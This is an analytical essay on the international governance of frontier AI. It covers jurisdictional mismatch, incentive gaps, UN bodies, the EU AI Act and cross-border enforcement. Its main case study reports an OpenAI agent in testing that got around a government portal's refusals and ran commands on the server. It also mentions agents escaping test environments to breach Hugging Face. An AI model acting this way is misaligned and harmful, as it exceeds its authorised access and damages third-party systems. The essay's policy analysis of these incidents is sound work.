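# Jurisdictional mismatch and incentive gaps in the international governance of frontier AI

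## Who builds frontier AI and what intergovernmental bodies can do about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. Unlike a narrow system, such as a chess program or a fraud filter, a single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a contract. Many of these systems can now also act as agents, carrying out long chains of steps on a computer with little supervision. Because the definition is relative, the systems it covers change every few months. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and people in almost every country use them.

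International governance of frontier AI is how states try to manage its effects together, through measures ranging from shared scientific reports to treaties and inspections. It faces two recurring problems. Jurisdictional mismatch exists when the area a problem affects differs from the area the responsible authority governs. An incentive gap exists when an actor's own gain from cooperating is so much smaller than the combined gain to all affected parties that the actor does not cooperate. How serious these problems are depends on where the developers and their computers are, and on what powers states have given to the bodies they have set up.

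*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives the usual account of why borders matter in governing AI. People can reach an AI product from abroad, so someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack computers in a third. Accidents can also spread across borders. The paper concludes that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it. Economists call such cross-border harms externalities, meaning costs or benefits of an action that fall on others and that the actor does not count.

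In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries. The incident is direct evidence that agents can escape a developer's test environment. Because both companies are headquartered in the United States, it is only indirect evidence that such failures can cross national borders.

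### Where the developers and the computers are

Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all leading general-purpose models, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A frontier developer's host state is the state where it is incorporated or does its main development work, so these two countries are the host states for almost all leading systems.

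In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models (about 55 per cent), Chinese institutions 35 (33 per cent) and the rest of the world 13 (12 per cent), according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, which The Indian Express quotes in *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Computing power is more concentrated. Developers train frontier models on clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips that work as one machine. According to the same report, 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere.

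"Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so the 13 models from elsewhere overstate how many countries can compete at the frontier. The computing figure covers only known clusters and counts them by location, regardless of who owns or rents them. Elsewhere, The Indian Express presents it as a share of global AI computing capacity, which a list of known clusters can't support.

China produced a third of the notable models with only 15 per cent of the computing power, perhaps because Chinese developers train smaller models, rent machines abroad or run unlisted clusters. A state that holds most of the chips therefore does not necessarily produce most of the models.

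Some states without a leading developer also matter because their companies help make advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were using export controls to keep certain chips and chip-making equipment from China. National governments ran these controls, which were the only working controls on AI inputs that Ho and colleagues could cite at the time.

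### What a state can do and what it can lend

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, judge cases and enforce decisions. The word also means the territory where the state holds that authority. The thesis *Jurisdictional Integration* defines jurisdiction as the recognised authority to govern by domestic law. The powers to make rules, judge cases and enforce decisions are worth distinguishing because some extend further than others.

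A country with no frontier AI developer of its own can still require a safety test for every frontier model before release, including models built abroad. If a citizen sues an American developer for harm from an untested model, a local court may well hear the case and find for the citizen. But if the developer refuses to pay or to hand over its test results, and has no office, staff or money in the country, the authorities can do little beyond blocking the product at home or asking American courts for help. They cannot send officers into a data centre in Texas, because a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent.

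The host state, by contrast, can both make rules for a developer and enforce them. In an opinion piece, Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, describes a case from mid-2026 in which an export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the US Department of Commerce authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. By his account, the White House made both decisions, and European officials complained publicly about their dependence on Washington. Users outside the United States had no part in the process.

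An intergovernmental body is an organisation or forum whose members are states. It normally has only the powers those states agree to give it in a founding treaty or resolution, and it has no territory, taxpayers or police of its own. A treaty creates no duties for states that have not joined it. The UN Security Council comes closest to an exception, since the UN Charter obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions on threats to peace, including sanctions. But states accepted that obligation when they joined, and the United States and China are two of the five permanent members that can veto such decisions.

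States can still consent to give an international body substantial powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, inspects nuclear facilities under its safeguards to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Accascina treats the agency as a precedent for AI. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union looked as unlikely to accept outside scrutiny in 1953 as the United States and China do now, yet the agency existed by 1957.

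The International Atomic Energy Agency is a weaker precedent for inspecting frontier AI developers than it may seem. Its comprehensive safeguards came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature only in 1968, and they apply to states that renounced nuclear weapons. The two leading nuclear powers never put their weapons programmes under the agency's inspectors. With frontier AI, inspectors would most need to visit developers in the two leading states.

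### What states have granted so far

Five arrangements matter most for frontier AI. The table sets out their powers as of October 2026.

| Body | Membership | Mandate | Binding force | Access to developers | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts from 37 countries, serving in a personal capacity | Annual report and thematic briefs on existing research; non-military AI only | None | None by right; may consult outside experts informally | None |
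| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to governments and other stakeholders, including companies | Yearly meeting of up to two days; non-military AI only | None; the co-chairs write a summary | None by right; developers may attend | None |
| OECD reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct | The G7 wrote the code; the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, runs the reporting; developers choose whether to report | Publish developers' answers to common questions about how they manage risk | None; voluntary | Only what a developer chooses to disclose | None |
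| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | States inside and outside Europe, and the EU; signatories include the United States and the United Kingdom, not China | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law; national defence lies outside its scope | Binds parties that have ratified it, once it is in force | None directly; each party acts through its own law | None over developers; parties report to one another |
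| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (until December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) | Founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Shared research and methods for testing advanced AI | None | None as a network; some national institutes test models by agreement with developers | None |

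Nothing in the last column could worry a developer. The only entry in the binding-force column, the Council of Europe's convention, needs a qualification. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, before it is obliged to carry it out, and the convention comes into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Even then, its duties fall on states. A party must address the risks from private companies, but it may choose between applying the convention's obligations to them and taking other suitable measures. The convention would therefore affect an American developer only through whatever American law came of it.

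Governments have made the most practical progress on access to frontier models, and they have done so without a treaty. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test these models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as Accascina notes. In return, the developers can cite the testing when critics claim that nobody is overseeing them. Accascina proposes that the UN set up a small evaluation unit and invite the developers to extend the same agreements to it. This would give a body open to all states such access for the first time. But like the British and American institutes, the unit could lose access if a developer disliked the terms and declined to renew its agreement.

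The UN General Assembly created the two UN bodies by resolution in August 2025 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Under the resolution, the panel synthesises and analyses existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs. The resolution does not let the panel order tests, summon companies or demand documents. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September. That is quick for a body with no investigators, but the panel still depends on what others choose to make public.

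The panel's seats are spread across countries much more widely than the industry is. No more than two of the forty members may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats, or a tenth, while their two countries have nine-tenths of the known computing power. This spread gives the panel a claim to speak for states that have no laboratory of their own, but no power over the laboratories.

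The Global Dialogue is a meeting, first held in Geneva in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the first session drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The second session, in New York in May 2027, is slightly more ambitious. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to staff both bodies within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate.

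The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Such agreement is easier to reach on bodies that cannot oblige anyone to do anything. The Assembly may reconsider the bodies' terms at its eighty-second session, from September 2027 to September 2028. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that he expects no material change at the UN in the short run. He added that any member state can propose a new resolution at any time. Further change therefore depends more on whether the states that matter want it than on the calendar, and Oweke doubts that Washington wants it.

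In 2023, Ho and colleagues found several bodies trying to build consensus on AI and some early standard-setting, but little implementation support, oversight or certification. Since then, a scientific panel has been set up to support consensus-building, and the testing institutes now have a network. Oversight has hardly changed. Accascina wrote in 2026 that there was still no multilateral body with technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and no shared system for countries to report AI incidents across borders.

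### Why the European Union is different

The table does not list the EU as a body in its own right because its 27 members have pooled authority, which goes well beyond agreeing to cooperate. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass it. On most subjects, the member governments decide by qualified majority, together with the elected European Parliament, so a law can bind a state whose government voted against it. National courts must follow the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate and fine companies in the fields that member states have assigned to it.

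The EU therefore has some of each of the three parts of jurisdiction. Under its AI Act, the Commission itself supervises providers of general-purpose models, including foreign providers that sell in the EU. None of the five bodies in the table has comparable powers.

This authority still rests on the consent of the member states, which conferred it by treaty, kept national security for themselves and may leave, as the United Kingdom did. They also took decades to pool it, as neighbours with closely linked economies, so their example is poor evidence that the United States and China would do the same for AI. Little of the AI industry the EU regulates is on its own territory. All of its members fall within the "rest of the world", which produced 13 notable models in 2025 and had a tenth of the known computing power.

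### The 1999 vocabulary of gaps

The terms for these problems are older than frontier AI. *Global Public Goods* (Kaul, Grunberg and Stern, 1999), a book for the UN Development Programme, argued that many of the crises of the 1990s shared a cause, an undersupply of certain goods that benefit everyone. Its German-language summary, *Globale öffentliche Güter* (1999), defines a public good as one that nobody can keep others from consuming and that many can consume without using it up. Pure public goods, which have both properties in full, are rare. A global public good is one whose benefits reach across countries, generations and population groups.

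Safety from what frontier models might do is much closer to a public good in this sense than the models themselves are, since a developer can charge for a model or cut a user off. If no developer anywhere releases a system that helps people make a new pathogen, a farmer in Peru is protected whether or not Peru paid for any of it, and that protection leaves no less for anyone else. In the typology in Simonis's review *Global Public Goods* (2000), this kind of safety would belong with peace, health and financial stability. These outcomes last only as long as somebody keeps producing them, and they are usually undersupplied.

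Kaul and her co-editors explain the undersupply with an example from banking that applies well to frontier AI. A bank can make large profits from risky loans, and if the loans fail, it loses at most its own capital. In a connected financial system, its collapse may bring down other banks and cost the public many times that amount. The bank has no reason to consider this additional cost when it decides how much risk to take.

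The editors identified three weaknesses in how governments were dealing with such problems. The jurisdictional gap is the mismatch between problems that are now global and policy-making that is still national and separate. The participation gap is the exclusion of affected groups from international cooperation, which still takes place mainly among governments, with companies, civil society and marginalised people at its edges. The incentive gap is the failure to make rich and poor countries alike prefer to cooperate, because governments rely on development aid to carry out their agreements and neglect other means.

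Two of these gaps fit frontier AI only with some adjustment. The 1999 incentive gap mostly concerns carrying out existing agreements, while the broader sense of the term also covers states that never sign and companies that never volunteer. The participation gap has partly reversed. In 1999 the editors wanted to bring business in from the margins. In frontier AI, companies hold most of the expertise, and Oweke complains that they call for governments to act together but don't participate meaningfully when the UN discusses AI. States without developers, and their citizens, are now the ones on the margins.

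The book's sequel focuses more on the jurisdictional gap. In *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues describe a "serious mismatch" between the inclusive nature of many global challenges and governments' fractured policymaking. They recommend matching the group that makes a decision to the group it affects.

Simonis notes that in theory one can either strengthen authority above the state or shrink the problem to the size of a state, for instance with new trade barriers. The 1999 book favored a cycle in which each state first deals with the spillovers that arise on its own territory, states then cooperate on what remains, and the results feed back into national policy. Simonis judged this part of the book strong on analysis but weak on concrete measures. For frontier AI, the cycle would have to start in the United States and China, whose laws directly reach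 most of the developers.

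## What jurisdictional mismatch means and where it arises

A jurisdictional mismatch occurs when a problem affects a different area from the one the responsible authority governs. It appears when the people who could have prevented a harm are beyond the reach of the victims' government. A technology crossing a border does not alone create a mismatch. If a fraudster in Lima uses an American chatbot to cheat pensioners in Lima, the Peruvian police can arrest him no matter where the servers are.

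Governments also fail to control AI for reasons that have little to do with borders. Mismatch is the cause of a harm if the affected state could not have prevented it with its own powers, even with a sensible law passed in time and enough specialists to apply it.

Some problems in governing AI would exist even under a world government. Often a rule is missing only because a legislature with the power to pass it has not done so. In other cases the rule exists, but the regulator employs nobody who can judge whether a model meets it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that when Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November 2026, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do the testing would come from. Law can also arrive too late. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay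 by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman for Just Security, recalls David Collingridge's dilemma about new technology. Early on, control is easy but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, and by the time they do, control has become slow and expensive.

Regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a place with laxer rules or threatening to, is harder to separate from mismatch. Companies engage in arbitrage in response to differences between legal systems, but a mismatch can exist even when no company has moved or considered moving. Pressure to move can also exist without a mismatch. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a later review essay, gives the example of American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. The harm from that rule fell on the United States itself, and no other country suffered a harm that only the US government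 could have prevented. The two problems compound each other when a state that could protect foreigners holds back for fear of losing the company.

Jurisdictional mismatch in frontier AI takes three forms. Harm can occur outside the state that could have prevented it. States can make promises about decisions that firms make. Rules can apply only to sale or release when the dangerous act is development or internal use.

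### Harm from another state's territory: the Medicare portal

The best-documented case of cross-border harm by an AI agent did little damage. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

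The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

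News of the break-in therefore took about 93 days to reach the prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, neither side noticed the break-in. OpenAI then kept the discovery to itself for 30 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports. The Australian government took the remaining nine days to pass the message up to the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

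Albanese's government ordered a rapid review by its own agencies and on 10 November accepted all 18 recommendations. It published the recommendations but not the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that officials concluded the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the government also called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good" cybersecurity protections. That is hard to reconcile with an intrusion that nobody in Australia noticed for almost three months, and outsiders cannot check the reasoning while the report stays secret.

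Australian authorities had full control of their own side of the incident but depended largely on cooperation from OpenAI. They could examine their servers and close the security hole, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved off the ageing portal. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI do vládního* notes that Australia left the disclosure of such incidents entirely to the companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney in October. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. An Australian committee cannot enforce a summons in California, and police who wanted OpenAI's training records would normally need American help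 to get them.

It is less clear whether Australia could have punished OpenAI, because it never tried. Australian law forbids computer intrusion, and a government taskforce looked into whether OpenAI had broken it. Government sources thought this unlikely, according to an Australian ABC report relayed in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended, which makes them awkward to apply to a company whose software broke in without instructions. The review suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Australia could close this gap in its own law without the agreement of other countries.

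Jurisdictional mismatch explains only part of this case. A reporting duty might have led OpenAI to come forward weeks earlier, and a newer portal might have kept the agent out. The Australian government could have put both in place. But it had no power over the controls on OpenAI's test environment, which mattered most because they could have stopped the agent before it reached any Australian site.

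Australia has some leverage over OpenAI's work in California because the company wants to do business in Australia. The planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026). The duties under consideration include safety controls at every stage of a model's development, as UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* reports, citing The Guardian. Australia can therefore set conditions for development abroad, but checking that companies meet them is harder. A parliamentary committee has suggested that developers training offshore could satisfy the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Australia would then often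 rely on foreign institutes, some of which have access only because developers agree to it.

The Australian government is also trying to reduce the mismatch by becoming a host state. It encourages AI companies to train models in Australia because it believes this would give its authorities more "access and influence", Information Age reports.

### States make the promises and firms make the decisions

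Chesterman points out that the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, uses different wording for states and companies. In paragraph 23(a), states commit to ensuring by 2030 that their laws on digital technologies are "compliant with obligations under international law, including international human rights law". In paragraph 25(a), they only "call on" technology companies and developers to "respect international human rights and principles". The companies undertake nothing, since they are not parties to the document.

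This has limited significance because the compact is a political declaration, so no court could hold a state to paragraph 23(a) either. International law also usually reaches companies indirectly, through states that agree on a rule and then write it into their own law. Airlines, for example, follow international safety standards because national regulators make them. If every state kept its promise in paragraph 23(a), many companies would have binding duties regardless of paragraph 25(a).

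Almost every government made the commitment in paragraph 23(a), but its practical value varies greatly depending on who makes it. A law on frontier development passed in Kenya or Peru has little hold over the developers. Chesterman lists the decisions that matter as what companies build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when they release it. Private firms make these decisions, and most of the firms answer to the law of two states, so the other governments have made a promise about decisions taken outside their jurisdiction.

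OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach is an example of such a decision, because the company chose when to tell Australia, whom to tell and how much to say. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own "voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company now monitors models in real time during tests and had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours. The drop from 84 days to 48 hours, with no change in the law, shows that public pressure can influence a company and how much discretion OpenAI had all along. Kwon said the company would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

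Chesterman observes in his earlier essay that the structures of international organisations are badly suited to private participants and often hostile to them. He saw two possible remedies, which were to include the companies in international discussions or to reduce their size. Including them would bring in the real decision-makers, but it would not oblige them to carry out what was agreed. It would also give a formal voice to the parties that most need supervising.

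### Rules that begin at release

Product law usually takes effect when something goes on sale. A carmaker may crash as many prototypes as it likes on its own track, but the law applies before the public can buy the car. This makes sense when an unsold product can hurt few people outside the building.

The incidents of 2026 contradicted that assumption. Biometric Update points out that the Medicare intrusion, the Hugging Face incident and a set of cases in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems all happened during testing, before the systems had reached any customer. In the Anthropic cases, a configuration error had given the models internet access. An agent with a network connection can therefore cause damage abroad before there is a product to regulate.

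The EU's AI Act, the most far-reaching current law, applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may or may not include testing an agent with live internet access. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, and it can learn this well before release. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It is much less certain how far these duties cover a model used only in-house.

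California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from their own use of their models, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but the law defines these largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposed aggregate health statistics would probably not qualify, and if it did, the developer would have to report it to California, not to the Australian government.

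At the federal level, the United States reviews frontier models before release only through a voluntary process created by executive order. The government classifies its benchmarking, according to Chesterman, so other countries cannot learn how a model performed.

Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared American, European and Saudi rules and, according to Biometric Update, sees preventive regulation forming in all three places, with different scope and legal force in each. He proposes that developers of models with serious cyber capabilities confidentially notify a regulator before release, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. He worries that releasing such a model changes the threats everyone faces before anybody has committed an offence. In the Medicare case, however, notification just before release would have come too late, because the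 agent did its damage during evaluations, which come before such a notice.

For a host state, the lack of regulation on internal testing is a missing rule, which the United States could adopt if Congress wished. Other states face a jurisdictional problem. A state without developers normally gains authority over a foreign company when the company sells a product there, but a dangerous test can take place before any sale, and in some cases no sale ever follows.

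Australia's plan would partly get around this by making good conduct during development a condition of doing any business in Australia. It would have less power over a developer that sells nothing there. Such a developer could still run an agent that breaks into an Australian server, or publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which Australians could download. The government wants to make evaluations mandatory for open models too, but it is hard to see how it could enforce this against a foreign publisher with no Australian business.

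### Does a transnational technology need a transnational authority?

People often move straight from the fact that AI crosses borders to the conclusion that its regulator should too. That is too quick. Letters and aircraft cross borders every day, and national authorities handle both under agreed rules, with no world postmaster or world aviation police. The book that Chesterman's 2026 essay reviews, Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, itself accepts that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that fit existing jurisdictions. A better version of the argument needs five premises:

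1. Frontier AI development in one state can cause serious harm in others.
2. The affected states cannot prevent enough of that harm with their own powers.
3. The host states, which could prevent it, will not do so sufficiently on their own.
4. Ordinary cooperation between national authorities will not make up the difference.
5. An authority above the states could do so, and states could actually create one.

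From these it follows that the world needs, and could have, a transnational authority over frontier AI.

The Medicare case supports the first premise about the route such harms take, but it is little guide to how serious they will be. Marles called its impact "relatively minor". The second premise is partly true. Australia can secure its own systems and use its market as leverage, but a smaller or poorer country can do less of both. The fourth is the hardest to judge, because governments have barely tried cooperation on frontier AI beyond research and voluntary testing. The fifth has the least evidence. The UN bodies created so far have no power over developers, and the states whose consent matters most have shown little interest in a body that would have such power.

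Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The best objection to the whole argument is that no authority is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies operating in the United States, so Congress could require them to contain their agents, report every intrusion abroad and compensate the victims. China has the same power over its developers and has shown that it will use it. According to Chesterman's earlier essay, it broke up Alibaba into six entities in a campaign that wiped trillions of dollars off technology companies' share values. On this view, the supposed gap in jurisdiction is a lack of political will in Washington and Beijing, and a new international body would not fix that.

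The objection is right about the law. A state can have enough authority over a frontier developer to take its models offline worldwide, as the American suspension of Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time and so shut everyone out, according to Biometric Update.

But the same episode supports the reply that a host state answers to its own citizens and not to the others it affects. The directive specifically excluded foreigners, who had no vote on it. Australians who dislike how Americans test AI agents can complain to Albanese, who can call Altman, but they have little other influence over American law.

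Suppose a safeguard would cost American developers 10 units and prevent an expected harm of 30, of which 6 would fall inside the United States. The world would gain 20 from requiring it, but the United States, counting only its own costs and benefits, would lose 4. In general, if a safeguard costs c and prevents an expected harm H, of which a share s would fall at home, a host state that looks after only its own citizens will require it when sH > c, while the world gains whenever H > c. The reply therefore applies when sH < c < H.

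The reply works best for harms of moderate size that fall mostly abroad, such as break-ins at foreign government websites, and is weaker for catastrophes. If the expected harm were 1,000 and 4 per cent of it fell on the United States, roughly its share of the world's population, the American portion would be 40, so a safeguard costing 10 would be worth requiring out of self-interest alone. A host state may still refuse to require it, but because it misjudges the risk or fears that a rival will pull ahead, not because it is indifferent to foreigners.

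Jurisdictional mismatch alone makes a stronger case for international rules on smaller harms than on catastrophic ones. This is a problem for some advocates of a global authority, who tend to emphasize catastrophe. For smaller harms, a global authority seems excessive, and a duty to notify and compensate foreign victims might be enough.

The behaviour of states fits the reply reasonably well. On 21 September 2026, twenty-two leaders signed A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks for mandatory testing before deployment and for states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Albanese signed it days after his office had learned of the Medicare breach. Biometric Update notes that the United States and China did not sign. Chesterman observes a similar pattern in the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, where states tended to be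 less willing to accept even non-binding commitments the more capable they were of deploying such weapons. States can refuse to sign a declaration for many reasons, and neither example proves that indifference to foreigners was the main one.

The reply also establishes only that the people exposed to a risk have no say over those who control it, which may be less than its supporters want. Kaul and her co-editors would have called this a participation gap as much as a jurisdictional one. An international body would not close that gap if the host states could block every decision.

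### Chesterman's objection to "we"

Arguments for global governance tend to say that "we" need it. Chesterman objects to this word in his review of Maas's book, where he counted over 400 uses of "we" in more than 600 pages and not one mention of an architect. Maas argues against the pessimism that treats AI as too speculative or too inevitable to govern, and he offers tools for designing institutions that can adapt as the technology changes. Chesterman admires much of this, but he argues that explaining why "we" need global governance does not explain why those who hold power would create it.

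Power over AI is also divided between states and companies. States can regulate markets, restrict supplies and punish companies, while companies control the technical decisions and much of the expertise that regulation depends on. Each may have little reason to use its power for a common end. Chesterman adds that "we" has so far meant a small group. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none.

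The word count is a bit unfair, since academic authors write "we" for many harmless reasons, but the substantive criticism does not depend on it. By Chesterman's account, Maas treats private companies mainly as participants in state-run institutions and only briefly considers that they might capture their regulators. If so, the book neglects the actors whose cooperation any design would need. Maas could answer, as Chesterman concedes, that his subject is the technology, not the people and corporations developing it.

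Chesterman's own earlier work has the same weakness. In 2021 he proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He ended a later Just Security essay by warning, without naming who would act, that global institutions "will need to be created swiftly" to avert a second catastrophe after a first. He was more specific about the obstacle, writing that the actors with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest have the least leverage.

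His criticism applies to the last of the five premises. Adding up everyone's gains can show that a transnational authority would be worth having, but not that any particular government or company would gain by building one. The word "we" makes it easy to mistake the first claim for the second.

### National policy that counts its effects abroad

The 1999 book on global public goods avoided some of this difficulty because its cycle of national and international policy starts with existing authorities. According to Simonis, the book proposed that each state draw up a national externality profile, in effect an account of the costs and benefits it sends across its borders.

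An American profile for frontier AI might list every known case in which an American developer's system entered a foreign computer without permission, when the developer found out, and when it told the victim. The Medicare entry would give the dates 18 June, 11 August and 10 September. The US government could compile the list without a treaty, and other governments could use it to press for better rules. This would address the objection that host states already have the authority they need, because it would involve them using that authority with foreigners in mind.

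The list would be only as reliable as its sources. Australia's own systems missed the intrusion; OpenAI found it by searching its old test runs, and reported it. KBC reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian sites. The committee had no independent way to confirm this. A profile would need a legal duty on developers to look for and report such incidents, with someone outside the company able to check.

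A profile also would not change who votes in American elections. A government that knows exactly what harm its companies do abroad may still decide that the domestic drawbacks of preventing it are too great. Affected states can make that decision harder by compiling the record themselves, using sources such as the incident reports that Australia plans to require. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has proposed cross-border incident reporting as a starting point for a UN convention on AI safeguards, according to Biometric Update. If enough states pooled such reports, they could assemble much of the American and Chinese profiles without waiting for either government to publish them.

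## How far national law reaches beyond borders

If national laws reached far enough, there would be little need for an international body for frontier AI. The European Union and the United States already regulate AI well outside their own territory without a treaty. The EU sets conditions for any developer that wants to offer a model to its roughly 450 million inhabitants. The United States decides who abroad may buy the most advanced AI chips, and for part of June 2026 it also decided who could use two American models.

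### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law accepts several grounds for regulating conduct abroad. The oldest is territory, which also covers acts that begin in one country and finish in another. If an AI agent running in California breaks into a server in Australia, Australia may regulate the act because part of it happens there. States may also regulate their own nationals, including companies, anywhere in the world, so the United States could still regulate OpenAI if it trained its next model in Norway.

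Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate foreigners acting entirely abroad if their conduct has substantial effects at home. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American appeals court applied US competition law to a cartel that foreign aluminium producers had formed in Switzerland, because they had meant it to affect American imports. Other governments resented such claims, and in 1980 Britain passed a law that let ministers forbid British companies to comply with them.

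Conditions on market access cause less friction, because the state regulates only what companies offer on its own territory and a foreign company can avoid the conditions by not entering the market. The conditions can still cover what the company did abroad beforehand, as in Australia's plan.

States have much less power to enforce their laws abroad than to make laws about what happens there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Turkey could try a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The court gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but did not let them enforce those laws there without permission. Turkey was able to enforce its law against the officer because his ship had sailed on to Constantinople.

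Regulators struggle to collect fines from companies with no presence in their territory. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs it copied off the internet. France's data-protection regulator fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that EU law applies to it and has apparently not paid. American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments, so the Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable, which could expose them to enforcement if they travel to Europe.

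Unlike Clearview, the leading American developers have customers, subsidiaries and money within European regulators' reach.

### Market access: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models bind the provider, wherever it is based. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The duties apply once the provider first offers the model on the EU market in the course of business, whether free or paid, including over the internet. Before doing so, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities. The Act reaches further for finished AI systems than for the models inside them. It can cover an Indian company that never sells in Europe but uses an AI system to screen job applicants for a German employer.

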